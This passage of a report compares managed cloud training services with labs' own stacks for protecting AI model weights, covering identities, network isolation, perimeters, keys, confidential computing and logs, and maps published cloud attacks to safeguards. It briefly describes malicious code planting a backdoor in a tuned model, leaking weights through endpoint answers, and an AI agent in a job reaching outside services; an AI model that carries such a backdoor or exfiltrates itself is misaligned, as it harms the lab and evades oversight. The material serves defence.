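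A lab that pre-trains on machines it controls can still put a copy of the weights on a provider's service to sell access to the model. Vertex AI, for example, serves other companies' models, as Google's 2025 bulletin about misrouted responses showed. Neither ModeLeak nor Hadad's research shows that those models were exposed, since both studied endpoints that customers had set up.

### The controls compared

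| Control | Managed training service | Lab's own stack on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Job's identity | Google's service agent by default on Vertex AI; an identity in the customer's account on SageMaker and Azure | The lab chooses an account for each machine |
| Outgoing traffic | Open to the internet by default on Vertex AI and SageMaker; the customer can block it | The lab writes the firewall rules |
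| Separation between jobs | The provider decides what jobs share on its side | The lab decides, and has to build the separation |
| Images | The customer supplies the training container; the provider supplies the machine's operating system | The lab chooses or builds both |
| Logs | The customer sees activity in its own account | The lab also sees what happens on the machines |
| Encryption keys | The service uses the customer's key on the customer's behalf | The lab can encrypt files itself before storing them |
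| Time of patching | The provider decides for its own systems; the customer updates the SDK and some images | The lab decides, and may be late |
| Access by the provider's staff | Possible, with logs of some of it | Still possible, because the provider controls the hardware |

Running its own stack helps a lab most with separation and logging. When one Vertex AI deployment could read another's model, the customer could not restrict the shared account's permissions or see its activity in the tenant project. A lab that made the same mistake on its own cluster could restrict the account and see its activity, but only if it noticed the mistake.

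### A customer-supplied service account

Replacing Vertex AI's default identity with a custom service account reduces what hijacked code can reach. It also brings back the `actAs` check on the caller.

But the person who starts the job chooses the account. An engineer who wants the service agent's broader permissions can leave the account field empty, and Vertex AI will use that agent by default. A custom account therefore protects the lab from a malicious library in an honest engineer's job. To protect itself from the engineer, the lab also has to cut the default agent's permissions or restrict who can create jobs. Cutting the agent's permissions may break older jobs that depend on it to read their data.

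Using the account can also mean giving Google's identities new rights. If a lab keeps its service accounts in a separate project, it must let Vertex AI's main service agent create tokens for any account that a training job uses. To use such an account for predictions as well, the lab must give that agent the Service Account Admin role over it. An attacker who took over the main agent could then act as the lab's restricted account. This route is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it, since the published attacks took over other Google identities.

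Narrowing the account does not narrow the token's scopes, which customers could not edit on Agent Engine when Unit 42 tested it.

### Blocking outgoing traffic

SageMaker's training and serving containers can reach the internet by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that a malicious library could use this connection to send a customer's data to a remote computer. Customers can route the traffic through their own private network and filter it there, but they may misconfigure the network. They can instead use a setting called network isolation.

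With network isolation, SageMaker uses the execution role to download the training data from S3 outside the container. The customer's code then trains on the local copy, and SageMaker uploads the saved model when training finishes. The container can't make outgoing calls to any service, including S3, and SageMaker gives it no AWS credentials. If a job uses several machines, their containers can communicate only with each other.

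This setting removes the weakness most of the attacks used, because code that doesn't have to fetch its own data doesn't need a token. Aqua's malicious model would still have run in an isolated container, but it would have had no credentials for changing Glue's scripts.

Network isolation breaks code that queries a database or reports its progress to an outside website, and AWS lists two of its own containers that can't use it because they need access to S3. Malicious code can still hide data in the model files it saves, which SageMaker then uploads to storage that an accomplice might be able to read. AWS describes the setting for training jobs and deployed models, so notebooks need separate protection.

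Google's main equivalent is VPC Service Controls, which puts a perimeter around a customer's projects and the services they use. Without a perimeter, according to Google Cloud, the tenant project that runs a job keeps its default internet access, and its traffic leaves from Google's environment without passing through the lab's firewall. With a perimeter, Google blocks this route, and any traffic the lab wants to allow has to go through a proxy server in the lab's own network.

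The perimeter also blocks requests from outside it unless the lab has allowed their source, even though Vertex AI's interfaces are on the public internet. If the lab has also put Cloud Storage and BigQuery inside the perimeter, an attacker who copies a token to their own computer can no longer use it there to read the lab's files. Google recommends including every service that a perimeter can protect.

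But the attacker could still use the token from inside the job. In ModeLeak's custom-job attack, for example, the code could have read every bucket in the project without leaving the perimeter. A dishonest employee could then have copied the files to a bucket they were allowed to open.

The lab has to create the perimeter before it deploys agents or creates endpoints. According to Google Cloud, an AI agent deployed before its project joined the perimeter stays unprotected and keeps its internet access. Deploying a model to an endpoint that predates the perimeter fails, so the lab has to create a new endpoint. A lab that expects old agents to fail in the same way could leave one exposed without getting an error.

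Vertex AI also can't log a model's requests and responses inside the perimeter, so the lab loses a record that could help it investigate misuse. Pipelines can't download packages from the public Python index either, so engineers have to build them into the container image or keep them in a private repository. This takes more work, but it lets the lab check each library before it runs in the same environment as the weights.

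A job may also carry out the actions of an AI agent, which could try to reach an outside service. A lab may therefore need these limits even when no outsider has gained access to the job.

### Separate projects and named buckets

On Vertex AI, putting each sensitive model in its own project should keep a poisoned model away from the others. It also makes the default service agent less dangerous, because even an agent that can read everything in its project can then read only one model and its data.

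The lab has to set up permissions, keys and a perimeter for each new project, and it needs a way to move models between projects. Vertex AI can copy a model using an account that the customer supplies, which needs access to the model in its original project. If the lab doesn't remove that access after the copy, anyone who takes over the account can bypass the separation between the projects.

New projects were also more exposed to the bucket squatting attack that Hadad found. Before Google's fixes, a lab that moved its most valuable model to a new project and uploaded it with the default settings could have sent it to an attacker's bucket.

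Specifying a staging bucket that the lab owns would have prevented the theft, but somebody has to specify it in every upload, including those from old scripts. It also doesn't protect against colleagues who can write to that bucket. In XM Cyber's attack on Agent Engine, the attacker chose the bucket, so a rule that honest engineers follow would not have helped. An enforced perimeter might have helped if it had stopped the service from reading a bucket outside the lab's projects.

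### Why a customer-managed key does not stop a hijacked identity

Google, Amazon and Microsoft encrypt stored files by default with keys the providers manage. A customer-managed key lets the lab decide who can use the key, when to replace it and when to turn it off. Many companies need this control to satisfy auditors, but it does not necessarily keep a thief from reading the weights.

On Google Cloud, someone who wants to read a file encrypted with a key the lab controls makes an ordinary request and never handles the key. Cloud Storage first checks whether the requester may read the file. According to Google Cloud, the Cloud Storage service agent then decrypts the file automatically, as long as the lab has not disabled the key or revoked the agent's permission to use it.

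Let *i* be the identity making the request, *f* the file, *s* the storage service's agent and *k* the key. The request succeeds if

Read(*i*, *f*) ∧ Decrypt(*s*, *k*) ∧ Enabled(*k*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The requester *i* appears only in the permission to read the file. If an attacker obtains the token of a service agent that can read the weights, Cloud Storage decrypts the weights for the attacker just as it would for a legitimate training job.

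AWS adds a check. S3 checks whether the user or role that sent the request may decrypt with the key, so the condition becomes

Read(*i*, *f*) ∧ Decrypt(*i*, *k*) ∧ Enabled(*k*)

Encrypting model weights with a key that a role cannot use can stop that role from reading them, even if its storage permissions are too broad. SageMaker's older default role could read every bucket in the account. If another team had encrypted its weights this way, S3 would have denied a request for the file from notebook code using that role. The code might still have been able to overwrite the file, because an uploader can choose a different kind of encryption unless the bucket's policy forbids it.

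The AWS check does not protect a file from misuse by the identity that is supposed to use it. A role that trains on encrypted data needs permission to decrypt it, and malicious code running under that role has the same permission.

Vertex AI also has to use the key itself, so the lab gives the platform's main service agent permission to encrypt and decrypt with it, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK*. Google then encrypts the training machines' disks with the key, including the copies of the code and data on them. For endpoints, it encrypts the model's files but not data in memory. Vertex AI does not support customer-managed keys for tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and its published list of supported tuning pipelines includes only BERT, T5 and image generation on GPUs.

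The key is more useful after a lab discovers an intruder. If the lab disables the key, further reads fail and Vertex AI automatically removes deployed models that use it. The lab's own jobs and customers lose access at the same moment. Any copies the intruder has already made remain readable, because Cloud Storage decrypted the data before sending it.

Replacing the key, which a lab might do after a suspected theft, would not lock the intruder out. Cloud Storage encrypts new files with the new version of the key but keeps using old versions to decrypt existing files. After the lab disables every version, someone with the right permissions can still list the encrypted files, read most of their metadata and delete them.

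A lab can also keep the key in a system outside Google. If the key is unavailable, Vertex AI rejects requests for the encrypted resources. This lets the lab cut off access without depending on Google, but while the key is available, Vertex AI will still decrypt them for a hijacked identity.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing is meant to protect data in memory. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the provider's software outside the machine, and the staff who run that software, cannot read it. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its H100 chip, which blocks outside access to the GPU's memory and encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the processor.

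A lab can store its weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that proves what it is running. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of the chip and the software that the machine loaded. The lab's key server compares the record with an approved version and sends the key if they match. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

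Confidential computing reduces how much a lab has to trust the provider, but the approved software can still read the weights. If the lab approves an image that contains a malicious library, the attestation will be correct and the library can read everything. The code can still request a token if the machine has a metadata server. Confidential computing would not have stopped any of the attacks described earlier, because none of them depended on reading a virtual machine's memory from outside.

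It is also harder to use on a managed service, because the lab has to know exactly what software a genuine machine should load, while the provider builds part of that software and may change it without notice. In October 2025, security researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys behind attestation. A provider's staff are among the few people who could attach such equipment.

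### Logs of access by the provider's staff

Google's Access Transparency records what Google's staff do when they access a customer's content. It supports custom training, model tuning and serving on Vertex AI if the customer's project belongs to an organisation account. Ordinary audit logs record what the customer's own employees do.

According to Google Cloud, the logs don't cover access when a customer uses its own container to serve a custom-trained model. A lab with an unusual model is likely to need its own serving container, so it could have a record of staff access during training but none after deployment.

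Google also leaves an access out of its Access Transparency logs if the law forbids telling the customer, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*. If the customer has given Google's staff access through its own permissions, Google records the access in the ordinary audit logs instead. The same list excludes Google's standard automated systems. A poisoned model that reads neighbouring models' weights uses a machine's account, not an employee's, so its access would probably not appear in the Access Transparency logs.

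Even with a complete log, the lab learns of an access only after it has happened. The log may deter a curious employee and help with an investigation, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying a file.

### Machine images and the time of patching

A training container shares the operating system of the machine it runs on, and on a managed service the provider supplies that system. Since August 2025, HyperPod customers have been able to use their own machine images, so a security team can add its monitoring tools and settings before any job starts. *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports custom AMIs (Amazon Machine Images)* (2025) specifies that customers must build these images on AWS's public ones, so the custom images inherit any flaws in AWS's.

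AWS scans its public HyperPod images for critical flaws and retires those that have them, according to its *Public AMI releases*. HyperPod can also install patches automatically, and AWS says this can be done without disrupting running jobs. But a lab that uses a custom image has to patch every component itself, including those from AWS.

A lab can keep running a cluster on an old image after AWS stops supporting that image, but it can't use the image for a new cluster. AWS makes the customer responsible for any flaws that result. A managed cluster can therefore be as out of date as one that a lab runs itself.

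Labs have a reason to postpone software updates, which can interrupt training. A 2025 copy of AWS's *Updating the SageMaker HyperPod platform software* warns that a manual update makes every machine in the cluster unavailable, and it recommends stopping all work first. The update also erases data on each machine's system disk. If a lab stops 10,000 chips for two hours, it loses 20,000 chip-hours, not counting the time needed to restart the run. A fine-tuning job on eight chips would lose only 16 chip-hours in the same pause.

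The lab has no say in when a provider changes its own systems. The lab benefits when Google or Microsoft repairs a flaw overnight, but a provider can also change an identity's rights or scopes and leave the results of the lab's test from last month out of date.

### A confidential fine-tuning run

Suppose a lab has 13 unreleased models in one Vertex AI project, each with 70 billion weights that take up 140 GB. An engineer wants to fine-tune one of them on confidential medical questions, and the training image includes a library that an attacker has altered.

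With the default settings, the job runs as Google's service agent. The library requests its token and can read all 13 models, or

13 × 140 GB = 1,820 GB

as well as the medical questions and any other data in the project's storage. It can send them out through the tenant project's internet connection, without passing through the lab's firewall.

The lab could instead create a new project and put it inside a perimeter before creating anything else in it. The lab would copy in only the model it needs, then remove the access it used for copying. One bucket would hold the model and the medical questions, and another would receive the result. For uploads, the lab would set the staging bucket to a third bucket that it owns.

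The lab runs the job under a custom account that can read the input bucket and write to the output bucket. It removes the default agent's access to both buckets, or lets only two trusted engineers create jobs. It builds every library into the image. It keeps the encryption key in a separate project with different administrators, which Google Cloud recommends so that no single team controls both the data and its key.

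If the altered library gets past the lab's checks, it can now read one model instead of 13. It can't send the weights directly to the internet, and a token copied outside the perimeter won't work. The encryption key doesn't stop the library from reading the model, because the job has to read the model to train it.

The library could still damage the result or hide data in the output bucket for an accomplice to collect. It might also alter the model to behave badly in situations the attacker has chosen, and this may go unnoticed until after deployment. The lab therefore has to test the tuned model and limit who can open the output, even if every network control works.

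Serving the model creates another way to steal it, because malicious serving code could hide pieces of the weights in the answers the endpoint sends to users. This would be slow for a 140 GB model but much faster for an 84 MB adapter. The lab needs a separate account for the serving container, since the training account can read the medical questions, which the endpoint doesn't need.

### Which safeguard would have stopped which flaw

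In the matrix, "stops" means the published attack would have failed, and "limits" means the attacker would have gained less. The entries are inferences from the conditions in the researchers' reports, since nobody has published tests of every combination. The matrix omits confidential computing and logs of staff access because neither would have stopped any of these attacks.

| Flaw | Narrow identity for the job | Separate project or account | Named staging bucket | Blocked outgoing traffic | Customer-managed key |
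|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User starts a Vertex AI job as the service agent | No, unless the lab also cuts the agent's rights | Limits | No | Limits | No |
| Viewer opens a shell on a Ray cluster | Limits | Limits | No | Limits | No |
| AI agent on Agent Engine runs a malicious tool | Limits | Limits | No | Limits | No |
| Poisoned model copies other models on Vertex AI | Stops, if the poisoned model runs under it | Stops | No | Limits | No |
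| Malicious model on SageMaker alters Glue scripts | Stops | Stops | No | Stops, with network isolation | Limits |
| Storage user changes an Azure pipeline script | Limits, with single sign-on off | Stops, if that user's files have their own storage account | No | No | No |
| Attacker forges a file check in SageMaker's SDK | Limits | Limits | No | Limits, with network isolation | No |
| Stranger claims a Vertex AI bucket name | Limits what planted code can do | No | Stops | Limits | No |

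The Azure row shows why blocking internet access is not enough. In Orca Security's test, the altered script printed a secret, and Azure saved the output in storage that the attacker could already read. A lab running its own stack would have the same problem if people who could edit training scripts could also read the logs.

A perimeter would only partly have protected a customer from a bucket squatted by a stranger. It could have blocked an upload from a machine inside it, or stopped the service agent from reading the stranger's bucket. But an engineer who uploaded the model from a laptop outside it would still have given the stranger a copy. The customer's encryption key would not have helped, because the stranger controlled the bucket's encryption settings.

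On the Ray cluster, the available safeguards can only limit the attack, because the viewer still has root on the head node. Withholding the two cluster permissions, as Shparaga and Hasson recommend, would stop the attack they describe, even with none of the safeguards in the matrix in place.

### The case for managed services

A cloud provider can employ more security specialists than most labs, and its fixes reach many customers. AWS fixed the 2021 notebook takeover flaw for all customers without asking them to install anything. Google's own team found flaws in Vertex AI before outsiders had published any of the research described here. A lab that runs its own stack has to notice each new flaw in its scheduler, storage software, container system and operating system, and then find time to fix it.

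Labs and other companies do make serious mistakes in systems they run themselves. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers took over working Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. Ray did not require a login to submit jobs, and its developers disputed that this was a vulnerability because they expected users to run it on a protected network. By contrast, there is no public record of anyone exploiting the managed-service flaws.

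The comparison favours managed services less than it seems to. Outside researchers can find an exposed Ray cluster by scanning the internet, but only the provider can search its own systems for signs of an attack. A flaw in a provider's service can also threaten thousands of customers, while a mistake in one lab's stack exposes only that lab.

For a small team that fine-tunes open models, a managed service with a narrow identity and no internet access is probably safer than a cluster that nobody has time to maintain. A lab whose weights would interest a government has more reason to run its own cluster, because it can afford specialists and has more reason to want the machine logs and identities that a managed service keeps on the provider's side. It still depends on the provider's hardware and staff unless it owns the data centre.

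### Guidance on protecting weights since 2024

The research organisation RAND published the best-known early guidance for such labs in May 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and proposed five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. They advised labs to keep all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and use confidential computing.

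Managed serving makes RAND's advice about copies harder to follow. Vertex AI puts a second copy of a deployed model in a tenant project, where the lab can't monitor access to it. To follow the advice, a lab would have to count that copy and any adapters stored there, and decide whether each deployment is worth the additional exposure.

AI companies have since built on this guidance. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well a lab should protect models with certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held its weights, which should make stealing a large model slower and easier to detect.

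A Vertex AI customer could build something similar with a perimeter, because all permitted internet traffic then goes through a proxy that the customer runs. The proxy could cap the rate of outgoing data and raise an alarm when a job sends more than expected. A cap hardly delays the theft of an adapter, so the lab would also have to restrict where a job can send data.
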